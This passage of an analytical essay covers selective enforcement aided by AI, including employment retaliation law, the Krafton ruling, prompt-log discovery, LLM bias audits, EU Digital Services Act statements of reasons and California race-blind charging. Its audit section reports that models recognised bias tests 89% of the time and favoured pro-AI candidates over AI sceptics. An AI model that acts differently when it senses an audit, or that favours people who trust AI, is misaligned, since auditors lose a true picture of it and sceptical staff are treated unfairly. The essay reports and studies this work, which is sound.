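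In an American court, Ruth's initial case would be that she complained about discrimination and lost her job three weeks later. The firm would answer that she broke the data protection rule, and at this step it would not have to prove that this was its real reason. Ruth would then have to show that it was not the real reason, and that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Her breach makes that harder, but it doesn't defeat the claim. She could point out that the manager showed no interest in her messages until she complained, searched only hers, and did not know about the phone number until the chatbot found it.

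The result might be different if the chatbot had reported a breach that never happened. Many federal courts ask whether the employer honestly believed its stated reason, even if the reason was mistaken, so a manager who sincerely trusted a false finding could have a defence. Ruth would probably have no claim if she had complained about the office coffee instead of discrimination, even if the pretext were obvious.

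A British tribunal would also want to know the manager's real reason. In *Mr C Ward v Authenticated By Limited*, an Employment Tribunal case, the employer said it had dismissed the employee for misconduct. The first issue was whether the main reason was that he had made a protected disclosure, the legal term for whistleblowing, which would make the dismissal unfair. A separate rule makes it unlawful to punish someone for complaining about sex discrimination.

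If Ruth could not prove retaliation, she could still challenge the dismissal under *Burchell*. The manager probably believed she had sent the number, and the message itself would be reasonable grounds for that belief, but a chatbot's summary of it might not be. Clifford Chance cites an English ruling that an employer acts unreasonably if it disciplines someone based on information it has accepted uncritically.

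The investigation would be the firm's weak point, because the manager asked only for breaches. In *Nayfeh v Barclays Bank*, which Clifford Chance also describes, a Scottish tribunal found a dismissal unfair because the bank had investigated the evidence against the employee more rigorously than evidence that might clear him. Ruth's manager did not ask whether the rest of the team shared phone numbers in the same way, or whether anyone had told them to stop. Even with a better investigation, a tribunal might find dismissal too harsh for sharing one phone number.

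The firm might try to keep the grudge out of the decision by having the manager pass the chatbot's report to an HR officer who knows nothing about the complaint and would genuinely believe the stated reason for dismissal. But in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that when a manager hides the real reason behind an invented one, tribunals can treat the hidden reason as the reason for the dismissal. Ruth did commit the breach, so her lawyers would have to argue that *Jhuti* also applies when someone went looking for a breach and found a real one.

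### Krafton's changing reasons

A more elaborate version of this happened at a video game company, under a contract rather than employment law. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left three of the studio's leaders in control and let Krafton dismiss them only for serious causes such as fraud or intentional dishonesty. By May 2025, Krafton's forecasts implied a further payment of about $192 million.

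According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026), Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, consulted ChatGPT after a colleague warned him that dismissing the three would probably not cancel the payment. ChatGPT replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later drafted a strategy in case negotiations failed, and Krafton followed most of it. The strategy included taking control of the studio's publishing rights and preparing "systematic materials for legal defense".

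On July 1, Krafton dismissed all three leaders for intending to release the studio's next game too early. In court, it dropped that reason and argued instead that the two founders had largely stopped making games and that all three leaders had downloaded company data on a large scale. Vice Chancellor Lori Will accepted that both had happened and that the downloads were wrong. But Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them, and she found that the three had downloaded the data to protect the studio's work. Neither the reduced roles nor the downloads amounted to intentional dishonesty, so she ruled that the new justifications were pretexts and reinstated the studio's chief executive.

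Will also held that the new reasons would have failed even if they had met the contract's definition. Delaware contract law generally stops an employer from relying later on misconduct that it knew about but did not cite at the time. An employer that discovers misconduct after the dismissal must prove that it would have dismissed the person for that alone. The second rule comes from a US Supreme Court case about age discrimination, in which later-discovered misconduct could reduce what the employee recovered but did not defeat her claim. She quoted another court's warning that employers have a "strong incentive" to look for such misconduct and then conclude that it would have led to immediate dismissal.

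ChatGPT advised Kim on strategy and did not decide whether anyone had broken a rule, but the case is still useful because it shows how evidence of a chatbot's role can survive. Kim admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the payment. The court could still reconstruct much of the story because he had complained to one colleague about ChatGPT's answer and forwarded its strategy to another. If a manager deleted the log and told nobody, much less evidence would remain.

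### What a prompt log can prove

Each party in a British employment case normally has to give the other copies of every relevant document it holds. Lewis Silkin's *AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2025) explains that a "document" is anything that records information, which could include prompts, though the prompt together with its output is more likely to be sought. Rhodes and Hornsey's *Generative AI and dismissal* (2026) predicts that tribunals will compare the prompt, the reply and the evidence the employer relied on. It cites no decided case, but the prediction follows easily from the general rule. Clifford Chance adds that an employee may be able to get prompts through a data subject access request, a demand for the personal data an organisation holds about them.

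In Ruth's case, the log would record things that her manager might later remember differently.

| What the log records | Suggests pretext | Suggests a genuine reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first search | A week after she complained | Before she complained, or on a fixed schedule |
| Files searched | Only Ruth's | The whole team's |
| Question | "Find every rule Ruth has broken" | "Did this message break the rule or comply with it?" |
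| Number of runs | Several, with only the harshest reply kept | One, or several with every reply kept |
| Request for reasons | After the manager had decided to dismiss her | Before any decision |

A log can therefore help an honest employer. If Ruth's manager had run the same search on the whole team on March 1 and dismissed two men for sharing phone numbers, her claim of retaliation would be much weaker.

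The last row conflicts with legal advice. Rhodes and Hornsey recommend that managers use a chatbot only after deciding, and only to help draft the letter, because the law requires a person to form the belief in guilt. This protects the employer's case under *Burchell*. But in Liu's experiment, Chinese judges showed less bias when they wrote their own reasons before deciding, and more when somebody else wrote them. Rhodes and Hornsey partly address this by requiring the prompt to set out the manager's decision and the evidence for it, so that the letter's reasoning at least starts from the manager's own. However, a manager who had chosen a target in advance could follow the same advice, and the log would show nothing wrong.

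A prompt that looks incriminating can have an innocent explanation. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* describes a hypothetical manager who has legitimate grounds for dismissing a pregnant employee and asks a chatbot how to do it without being sued. The question could be used as evidence of pretext, although the manager might well have asked it out of nervousness. The context usually helps to show the motive. The HR Director's *Operations manager wins unfair dismissal claim* describes a British case, not involving AI, in which a managing director asked colleagues "what's the most we could be sued for?" if they just told an employee to go. In the same message, he considered moving the man's job to a warehouse to push him into resigning. The tribunal found that the firm was looking for an exit that would appear lawful.

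Text prepared in advance does not always prove that a manager had prejudged the case. Irwin Mitchell's *Is a dismissal likely to be unfair* describes an appeal in which a dismissed employee of a UK regulator argued that the disciplinary manager's script showed the outcome was already decided. The appeal tribunal rejected the argument.

### When an employer can withhold the prompts

American courts have so far mostly considered prompts that people wrote for a lawsuit. US law protects "work product", meaning material prepared because of litigation, so that neither side can simply take the other's preparation. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, from February 2026, a former employee without a lawyer admitted using ChatGPT to help draft her court filings in a discrimination case, and the company demanded everything about her use of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against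 You in a Lawsuit?* The court refused the company's demand. According to Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation*, the court called chatbots "tools, not persons", so she had not given up the protection by typing her thoughts into one.

Other rulings that year were mixed. A federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's chats with a consumer AI tool were not protected, partly because his lawyers had not asked for them. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge decided in June that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can be protected. In Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered the disclosure of an expert witness's prompts because they were part of her method, but the order is on hold while the plaintiff objects, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s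 AI Prompts* (2026).

Ruth's manager searched her messages before anyone had threatened to sue. That looks like ordinary management rather than preparation for a case, so the firm would probably have to hand over the prompt used for the search. It would have a better argument for withholding a later prompt, such as "How do I dismiss her without being sued?", because the manager was then thinking about litigation. If courts followed the Texas ruling, the firm might be able to withhold this most revealing prompt while disclosing the others. Under *Heppner*, it would probably have to disclose this prompt too, unless a lawyer had asked the manager to use the chatbot.

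The employee also needs the log to exist, and workplace systems tend to keep one. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), Copilot prompts and answers go into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. A manager who uses a personal ChatGPT account on a phone leaves no record in that folder. Clifford Chance advises employers to review how long they keep prompts, because the default period may be too short.

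### How HR audits test models

The log can show what the manager did, but a tribunal might also want to know whether the model treats some employees worse than others. An employer might answer with a bias audit. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested how much the results of such audits depend on their design. An earlier paper on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time and penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If that were generally true, an employer could pass or fail an audit by choosing the format.

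Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical emergencies to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put names that signalled race and gender on otherwise identical profiles, and had the models rate the profiles, accept or reject them, or rank them in groups of four. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The rates at which models shortlisted Black and white job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +0.2.

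Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The paper's title makes this sound more dramatic than it is, because both effects are tiny and the gap between them could be due to chance. The results are mostly good news about these models, at least for race and gender signalled by names.

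The models also recognised obvious audits, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on them. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equal. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference. But when asked what such a request was for, they said it was a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. If an employer shows an auditor that a model gives the same verdict on two files that differ only in name, that is therefore very little evidence of how the model treats real staff.

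*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured general attitudes to work by pairing opposite statements, much like the paired questions about Dana. A model rates how far it agrees, from −2 to +2, with the statement that remote work is better than office work, and then with the reverse. The second score changes sign before the two are averaged. A model that agrees with both statements (+1 each) therefore scores zero, so a habit of agreeing cancels out. One that agrees with the first (+1) and strongly rejects the second (−2, which becomes +2) scores 1.5 in favour of remote work.

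In BiasLab, Guey and colleagues asked ten models about six topics in 12 languages and collected 43,200 responses. All ten models leaned the same way on every topic, favouring female managers, older workers, remote work, the four-day week and AI-assisted hiring, and rating candidates with a career gap as equally capable. They tended to reject one statement more strongly than they endorsed its opposite, so an audit that used only one wording would misjudge the strength of the preference. The number of responses overstates the amount of evidence, because most came from near-repeats of the same statement, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. The models were also giving opinions rather than deciding disciplinary cases. A model that favours remote work might be more lenient towards someone who worked from home without permission, but BiasLab didn't test that.

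A model can also have preferences about AI itself. For *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 566 real résumés and made four versions of each, changing only the self-introduction. The candidate trusted AI, was sceptical of it, used it pragmatically, or did not mention it. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight. Seven models then chose between pairs of versions, with each pair shown in both orders. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

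| Model | Trusting against sceptical | Trusting against pragmatic | No mention against sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +81 | +37 | +13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +56 | −34 | +58 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +45 | −2 | +62 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +42 | +3 | +6 |

If there are no ties, a score of +45 means winning about 73% of comparisons. The sceptic lost to the enthusiast with every model tested, but the enthusiast did not reliably beat the pragmatist. The models therefore seem to penalise doubt about AI more consistently than they reward trust in it. Forced choices between near-identical résumés exaggerate the practical effect, and Mao and colleagues found that stance on AI mattered less than real differences in qualifications.

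They then had GPT-4o play company boards whose members shared one attitude to AI. Boards told to trust AI approved 86.5% of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, while boards told to be sceptical approved 14.9%. Since the researchers wrote the attitudes into the prompts, these results are better evidence of how GPT-4o plays a role than of how real directors behave.

If the résumé result also holds in disciplinary cases, a chatbot might judge an employee more harshly because she has objected to the firm's AI tools or to being judged by a chatbot. This could happen without anyone at the firm intending it, and an audit that changed only names would miss it.

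### An experiment with a whole staff handbook

None of these three papers had models judge misconduct. A direct test would give a model a complete staff handbook and the files of ordinary employees whom nobody had accused of anything. Researchers could start with the public archive of emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, though models have probably seen those in training. Anonymized records from a firm, used with its staff's consent, would be better. Experienced workplace investigators would judge the same files separately, so that the researchers could compare how often the model disagrees with the investigators to how often the investigators disagree with each other.

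The researchers should first report the share of ordinary employees found in breach, to replace the illustrative figure of 87% for a 200-rule code. They should run every file through the chatbot with both a neutral question and the instruction "Find every rule this person has broken", and check each alleged breach against the full handbook, including its exceptions.

To test for retaliation, the researchers would make two versions of each file that differ by one line. In one, the employee has recently complained about her manager, and in the other she has booked a holiday. If the verdict differed between versions in 10% of files, about 310 files would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise in findings against people who complained. The researchers would also need to run both versions repeatedly to measure chance variation, and check whether the model's rationales mention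 the complaint. Giving the same files to human managers would show whether the model is worse than the people it might replace. It could well be better, since it has no job or reputation to protect.

### European rules on automated employment decisions

European law regulates these decisions more directly than US federal law does, mainly by requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant, as the effects of dismissal clearly are. The article allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but people usually still have a right to human review.

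The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes decisions by a manager who properly considers the chatbot's answer before deciding, but it may not exclude those by a manager who merely signs off on it. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score. The managers in the Resume Builder survey who often let AI decide without human input would have difficulty complying with Article 22 if they worked in the EU. According to Clifford Chance, the UK adopted a more permissive version of these rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

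The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating staff. Employers that use such a system must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers about it beforehand. Ruth would also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. How these rules apply to her manager is less clear, because ChatGPT is not built for dismissals. However, someone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the heavier duties that the Act places on providers. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk employment rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. An employer's current duties therefore depend on the outcome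 of that proposal.

The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Requiring a human decision-maker protects workers against a platform that closes accounts automatically, but it would do little for Ruth, whose manager chose her file, wrote the question and signed the letter. The duties to keep logs and explain the system's role would help her more, because she could use them to find out when the search began and whose files it covered.

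## The EU's duty to give reasons for moderation decisions

Social media users in the EU already have a right to the kind of explanation that would help Ruth. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms to give reasons for nearly every restriction they place on a post or account. Users can challenge those reasons twice without going to court, and platforms must send a copy of them to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database held 2.8 billion statements by January 2024, four months after it opened. If compulsory reasons stop enforcers from choosing whom to punish, the effect should be visible here.

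### One photograph and five duties

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case of a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed one of the photos, and in December 2025 the photographer asked the Centre, an independent body that handles such disputes, to review the decision. The Centre's summary doesn't include Meta's messages to the photographer, so this account of the early stages relies on the law and Facebook's usual wording.

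Article 14 requires platforms to tell users in advance, in plain language, what they restrict and how they use algorithms and human reviewers. Platforms must also enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", and this duty is the closest the DSA comes to forbidding selective enforcement. The photographer could read Meta's nudity rule before posting, and had blurred both nipples in line with it. But the terms wouldn't show how often Meta enforced the rule, or against whom.

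When the platform removes the post, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the law or term that the post broke and why, and the ways to appeal. Where relevant, the platform must also say whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing example of a record for each decision whose contents are prescribed. The photographer should therefore have learned which rule Meta thought the photo broke, and what in the photo broke it.

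Article 20 lets users complain to the platform for free. The platform has to handle the complaint without discrimination and explain the outcome, and it can't decide by automated means alone. This ban leaves the same gap as the word "solely" in European data protection law, and users can't learn from the reply how closely anyone looked at the post. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a question about how the European Commission enforces the ban. If the photographer complained to Meta, the complaint failed, since the photo was still down when the Centre took the case.

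Under Article 21, users can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays, and the user pays little or nothing. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, asks the platform for the post and checks whether the decision fitted the platform's own policies, read with human rights in mind. It told the photographer that Meta had been wrong to remove the photo and should restore it, but show it only to adults. Such decisions aren't binding, but Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

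Article 24 requires platforms to send each statement, without personal data, to the Commission's Transparency Database. Facebook submitted 184 million statements in the second half of 2025 alone. None of them includes the post it concerns, so a photographer who searched the database to learn how Facebook treated other nudes could not see the images.

### Catch-all grounds and stock phrases

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of them on their own terms and 0.2% on the law. The problem is that the statements said little about which term applied and why, not that they relied on terms, which can be quite specific. Every Facebook removal under its terms cited "sections 3.2" of the terms of service. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them to describe the facts, one for content and one for accounts, and both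 said only that the item had been "determined to violate terms of use". In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok described the facts by saying that it had acted on its own initiative.

The online marketplace AliExpress gave more specific reasons, though mostly in Chinese. For instance, it told one seller that the brand name on a product listing was wrong. Platforms can therefore give specific reasons at scale, at least for product listings. The messages users receive may also be more detailed than the versions in the database.

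Giving only a section number, such as "section 3.2", as the ground for a decision has the same effect as a very vague rule. A platform could give it for any post, and the user can't dispute it without guessing what the platform objected to.

Platforms also assign each statement in the database a category, often a broad one. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. On five of the eight, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covered nudity, age limits, language requirements and banned goods. Platforms could add further categories and keywords but seldom gave useful ones. About 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword, and it was always "other".

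The form is partly to blame. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that one of its current 17 categories is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and that nudity is among the examples listed there. Anything that breaks a platform's terms fits this category, so a platform can truthfully choose it even when a more specific category also applies. Ranucci and colleagues overstate how often platforms do this, because they read the 99.8% figure as the share of statements in this category, when it is the share based on terms rather than law.

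### Differences between platforms

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), the newest large study, compares the database with platforms' periodic reports. It covers 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, after the Commission had standardised the reports and aligned the database with them. The last two columns of the table both count actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its terms, so they should roughly match.

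| Platform | Statements per monthly user | Own-initiative actions in the database | The same in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 2.00 | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 0.95 | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Facebook | 0.70 | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 0.18 | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| YouTube (actions exclude ads) | 0.11 | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
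| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| X | 0.003 | None | 20.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.003 | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |

Pinterest submitted almost 600 times as many statements per user as X. But X's report lists nearly 21 million actions that never reached the database, so this ratio doesn't reliably show how strict the two platforms are. Some of the mismatches between the reports and the database may come from different ways of counting, and the data don't show which figure is right.

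The automation field is no more reliable. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X recorded almost no automation but made nearly all its decisions on the day of the post, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Whether users learn that a machine judged their post therefore seems to depend on how each company defines "automated".

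### How often reviewers side with the user

Platforms reverse many of their own decisions when users complain, and outside bodies reverse more.

| Reviewer | Period | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal systems | Two years to February 2026 | About 30% of 165 million contested decisions |
| Outside bodies | First half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe | November 2024 to August 2025 | About two-thirds of cases where it saw the content |
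| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% of cases where it saw the content |
| User Rights, a German body | 2025 | 72% of cases with a substantive legal review |

The first row uses Commission figures from Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), and the second comes from Creatives Unite's *DSA*. The Centre's earlier report is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025). The User Rights figure comes from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights.

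Higher figures also circulate, but they include default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the disputed post within 30 days, and it did so in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions in the latest year. Platforms lost 88% of the time when defaults are counted, but a default shows only that the platform didn't cooperate. User Rights' overall figure of 84.4% has the same problem. According to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, YouTube said it withheld posts because the Centre lacked privacy safeguards, though it has since begun to share some.

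Even the figures based on real reviews don't measure how often platforms are wrong, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are mistakes. If users appeal one in ten of the mistaken removals and one in 500 of the correct ones, reviewers will see about 2,000 mistakes and 1,960 correct removals, and will reverse about half. Now suppose 20% of the removals are mistakes, but users appeal only one in 100 of the mistaken removals and one in 400 of the correct ones. Reviewers will again reverse half, even though the platform's error rate is ten times higher.

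Other kinds of selection skew the results in different directions. Platforms can concede early in a case, as they did in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, which probably removes some of the clearest mistakes from the substantive reviews. Campaign groups send batches of posts they have picked as clear violations. Three such groups supplied about half of the posts that platforms had left up and that Appeals Centre Europe was able to review. Appeals Centre Europe also reviewed fewer than 600 removals in a year, a tiny sample compared with 630 million statements in six months.

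The reversals matter to the people who win them, and nearly 50 million successful internal complaints is a strong argument for the DSA. But users who win before an outside body may still not get the outcome it recommends. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%.

### An LLM that drafts both rulings

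Outside bodies could face far more work if users learned about them. In *You Are Orthos*, Gradoni and Magnini guess that there could be 1.6 million disputes a year, extrapolating from the busiest quarter of Meta's Oversight Board. They propose an LLM system called Orthos to help. For each dispute, it writes two draft rulings from the same facts, one favoring the user and one favoring the platform, and a human adjudicator decides which is more convincing.

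Both drafts address whether the platform's action had a legitimate aim, was suitable and necessary, and struck a fair balance. A removal must pass all four tests to stand. An early version using ChatGPT-5 got this logic wrong, but GPT-5.2 applied it consistently to 45 real User Rights cases. In one case, a user had written that a public figure's head "must roll". The draft for the user treated this as a familiar idiom for demanding accountability, while the draft for the platform treated it as a violent statement that a platform could take literally.

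One of the researchers scored every draft from 1 to 5, where 4 meant reasoning close to publishable quality. The drafts in favour of users averaged 3.9 for persuasiveness, and those in favour of platforms averaged 3.5. These scores are weak evidence of quality because they come from a single rater who helped to design the system. Still, they support Grimmelmann and colleagues' point that an LLM can write convincingly for either side, although one draft was unconvincing when it had to defend an indefensible position.

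Orthos handles this sensibly by showing the adjudicator both drafts. A platform could use the same method but ask only for the draft in its own favour. The user would then receive a well-argued ruling and never see the draft for the other side.

Ranucci and colleagues cite work by Aspromonte and colleagues, who used LLMs to explain vague statements of reasons by finding the relevant sections of a platform's terms. This could help a user who has been told only "sections 3.2". But the model finds a clause that fits the removal, which may not be the clause that led to it.

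### Why this user and not the others

Suppose the Czech photographer had left the nipples visible and 50 other accounts had posted similar photos. A moderator who dislikes the photographer's politics searches only that account, finds the photo and removes it, while the other 50 stay up. The statement of reasons correctly cites the nudity rule. A human reviewer at Meta correctly rejects the complaint, and the outside body rightly agrees after comparing the photo with the policy.

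The DSA arguably forbids what the moderator did, because Article 14 requires objective enforcement. But the photographer would need evidence about the other accounts, and Article 17 doesn't require the platform to provide any. Whether the platform acted on a report is the only information in the statement that bears on selection, and it is of limited use. In its stock sentence, TikTok tells users that it acted on its own initiative, but not why it looked at them.

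LLMs would change the quality of these statements more than their cost, since stock phrases already cost nothing. Writing a specific reason for each of Facebook's 184 million statements, at two minutes each, would occupy more than 6,000 full-time staff for the half-year. Gemini 3.5 judged Bluesky posts for about a cent each, and at that price the statements would cost under $2 million. A platform could then meet the DSA's requirement for reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" for every post it removed.

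This would help people who have done nothing wrong. If Meta had told the actual photographer that the photo showed uncovered nipples, the photographer could have pointed to the blurring at once. People can show that a specific reason is false, provided it is the reason that actually drove the model's verdict. A specific reason wouldn't help the photographer in the hypothetical case, because there the reason is true. It might even make that removal look fairer than it was.

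### Whether the database allows a comparison

As defenders of the DSA can point out, researchers could compare millions of statements in the public database to find unequal treatment that no single statement reveals. But the database lacks most of the information they would need to do this.

| Needed to compare treatment | Available in the database |
|---|---|
| The rule that the platform applied | Often only a broad category or stock phrase |
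| How the platform found and judged the post | Yes, but reported inconsistently |
| What the post contained | No |
| Who posted it, and what else that person posted | No |
| Similar posts that the platform left alone | No |

The records can show trends. On October 5, 2023, YouTube applied about 732,000 restrictions, more than six times its usual daily number. Trujillo and colleagues could see that nearly all of them concerned ads, but couldn't find out what caused the spike. With better categories, a researcher might notice that a platform had revived a forgotten rule just before an election. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to make more of the optional detail compulsory, as do Ranucci and colleagues, and this would help. But the records still wouldn't show whether the platform had applied the revived rule to one party's supporters and spared the other's, because they leave out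 users and their posts for privacy reasons.

The gap in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix, because a platform writes no statement about a post it ignores. The dispute bodies supply some of the missing information, since users can also challenge a platform's refusal to remove something. In the latest year, Appeals Centre Europe upheld the removal of 42 posts for hate speech and found that platforms had wrongly left up 1,006 posts that people had reported as hate speech. Those 42 users had broken the rules, but so had many people whom the platforms left alone. This doesn't prove favouritism, because platforms miss a lot by accident and campaign groups went looking for the missed posts. The Centre also decides each dispute separately and doesn't match one user's post with another's.

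Researchers would need private data from the larger platforms to build a comparison group like the one for Bluesky. Article 40 of the DSA entitles approved researchers to request this data, but Ranucci and colleagues report that access has so far been unreliable.

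## Blind charging and tests for selective enforcement

The DSA requires platforms to explain decisions they have already made, while California has tried to change how prosecutors make theirs. Since January 2025, prosecutors there have had to begin many cases by reading a version of the file that hides everyone's race, a practice called race-blind charging. LLMs now do much of the redaction. The practice shows fairly clearly what hiding race can and can't do about selective enforcement.

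### Hiding race in a police report

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the first blind-charging pilot, which ran in a large American prosecutors' office in 2019 and 2020. The office was evidently San Francisco's. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports a trial there that lasted a few months.

The software replaced five kinds of detail with neutral labels: mentions of race, physical features such as hair colour, people's names, places, and police officers' names. Officers' names were hidden because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed. The software relied heavily on fixed patterns. For example, it treated "Main" as a street only if a number came before it or a word like "road" came after. It hid "Black" in "Black male" but left "black jacket" unchanged. Each person kept one label throughout, such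 as "Victim 1", so a prosecutor could still follow who had done what.

The researchers tested the redaction by measuring how well a reader could tell which cases involved a Black suspect. They used AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC in the batching tests. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Reader and material | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model with the full file, minus the recorded race | 0.92 |
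| Model with the redacted file | 0.75 |
| Researcher with redacted files, one at a time | 0.65 |
| Researcher with redacted files, in pairs | 0.70 |
| Model with only the alleged offence | 0.63 |

Prosecutors have to know the alleged offence, so 0.63 is about the best redaction could achieve. The Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* describes the result as close to the theoretical limit. That description fits the human reader's scores better than the model's. An LLM adjudicator would probably pick up more clues than a person, so it may be harder to blind.

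### Two decisions on each case

On the first working morning after an arrest, a prosecutor in the pilot read the redacted report and recorded whether the office would charge, probably charge, probably discharge or discharge the suspect. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. Prosecutors who changed their minds had to write down why.

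| Blind decision | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or probably charge | 187 | 95 |
| Discharge or probably discharge | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors reversed 35% of their blind decisions, mostly by dropping cases they had expected to charge. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that redaction may have made suspects seem less like people, or that prosecutors chose "charge" when unsure because they didn't want to justify reviving a case later. The full file adds evidence as well as the suspect's race, so a reversal alone isn't a sign of bias. But unlike an ordinary file, the paired record includes both decisions, so an auditor can take the cases that prosecutors would have dismissed blind and check whether they went on to charge one group more often than another.

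Blinding had no clear effect on charging. Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases they reviewed blind and 52% of the rest. After adjusting for factors such as the offence, the suspect's record and the prosecutor, the researchers estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a range from 0.6 to 1.4. If the charging rate without blinding is 52%, that range implies a rate with blinding of about 39% to 60%, so the pilot could have missed a large effect. There may also have been little bias to remove, because six years of earlier records showed no significant racial difference in charging after the researchers adjusted for the facts of each case.

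Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Race and Class*, a 2019 experiment by Robertson, Baughman and Wright, gave prosecutors invented cases with the suspect's race varied at random, and found no racial bias in their charging decisions. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also cite a study of 36,659 people in the federal system that traced much of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences to prosecutors' choice of charges, particularly charges with mandatory minimum sentences.

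### What California requires

California's legislature voted unanimously in 2022 to make two-stage review compulsory. Under section 741 of the Penal Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts must first decide from the redacted documents whether to charge. A second review then uses the whole file. If the two decisions differ, the office must record the reason and disclose it on request once the case is over. Offices must also collect data on the process for researchers. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging*, the same prosecutor must do both reviews, and if that person becomes unavailable, a colleague must start again from the redacted version.

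The blind review settles only whether to charge. Section 741 forbids prosecutors from choosing individual charges at that stage, so they choose them after they have learned the suspect's race. If the federal study is right about where the disparity arises, the choice of charges contributes more to it than the decision California has blinded.

The exceptions matter even more for selective enforcement. Offices may exempt homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence and several other categories, mostly for practical reasons. They may also exempt cases they investigated themselves and cases that began with a grand jury, which is understandable, since prosecutors can't forget whom they have been investigating. In these last two kinds of cases, a prosecutor is most likely to have picked the person first and looked for the crime afterwards.

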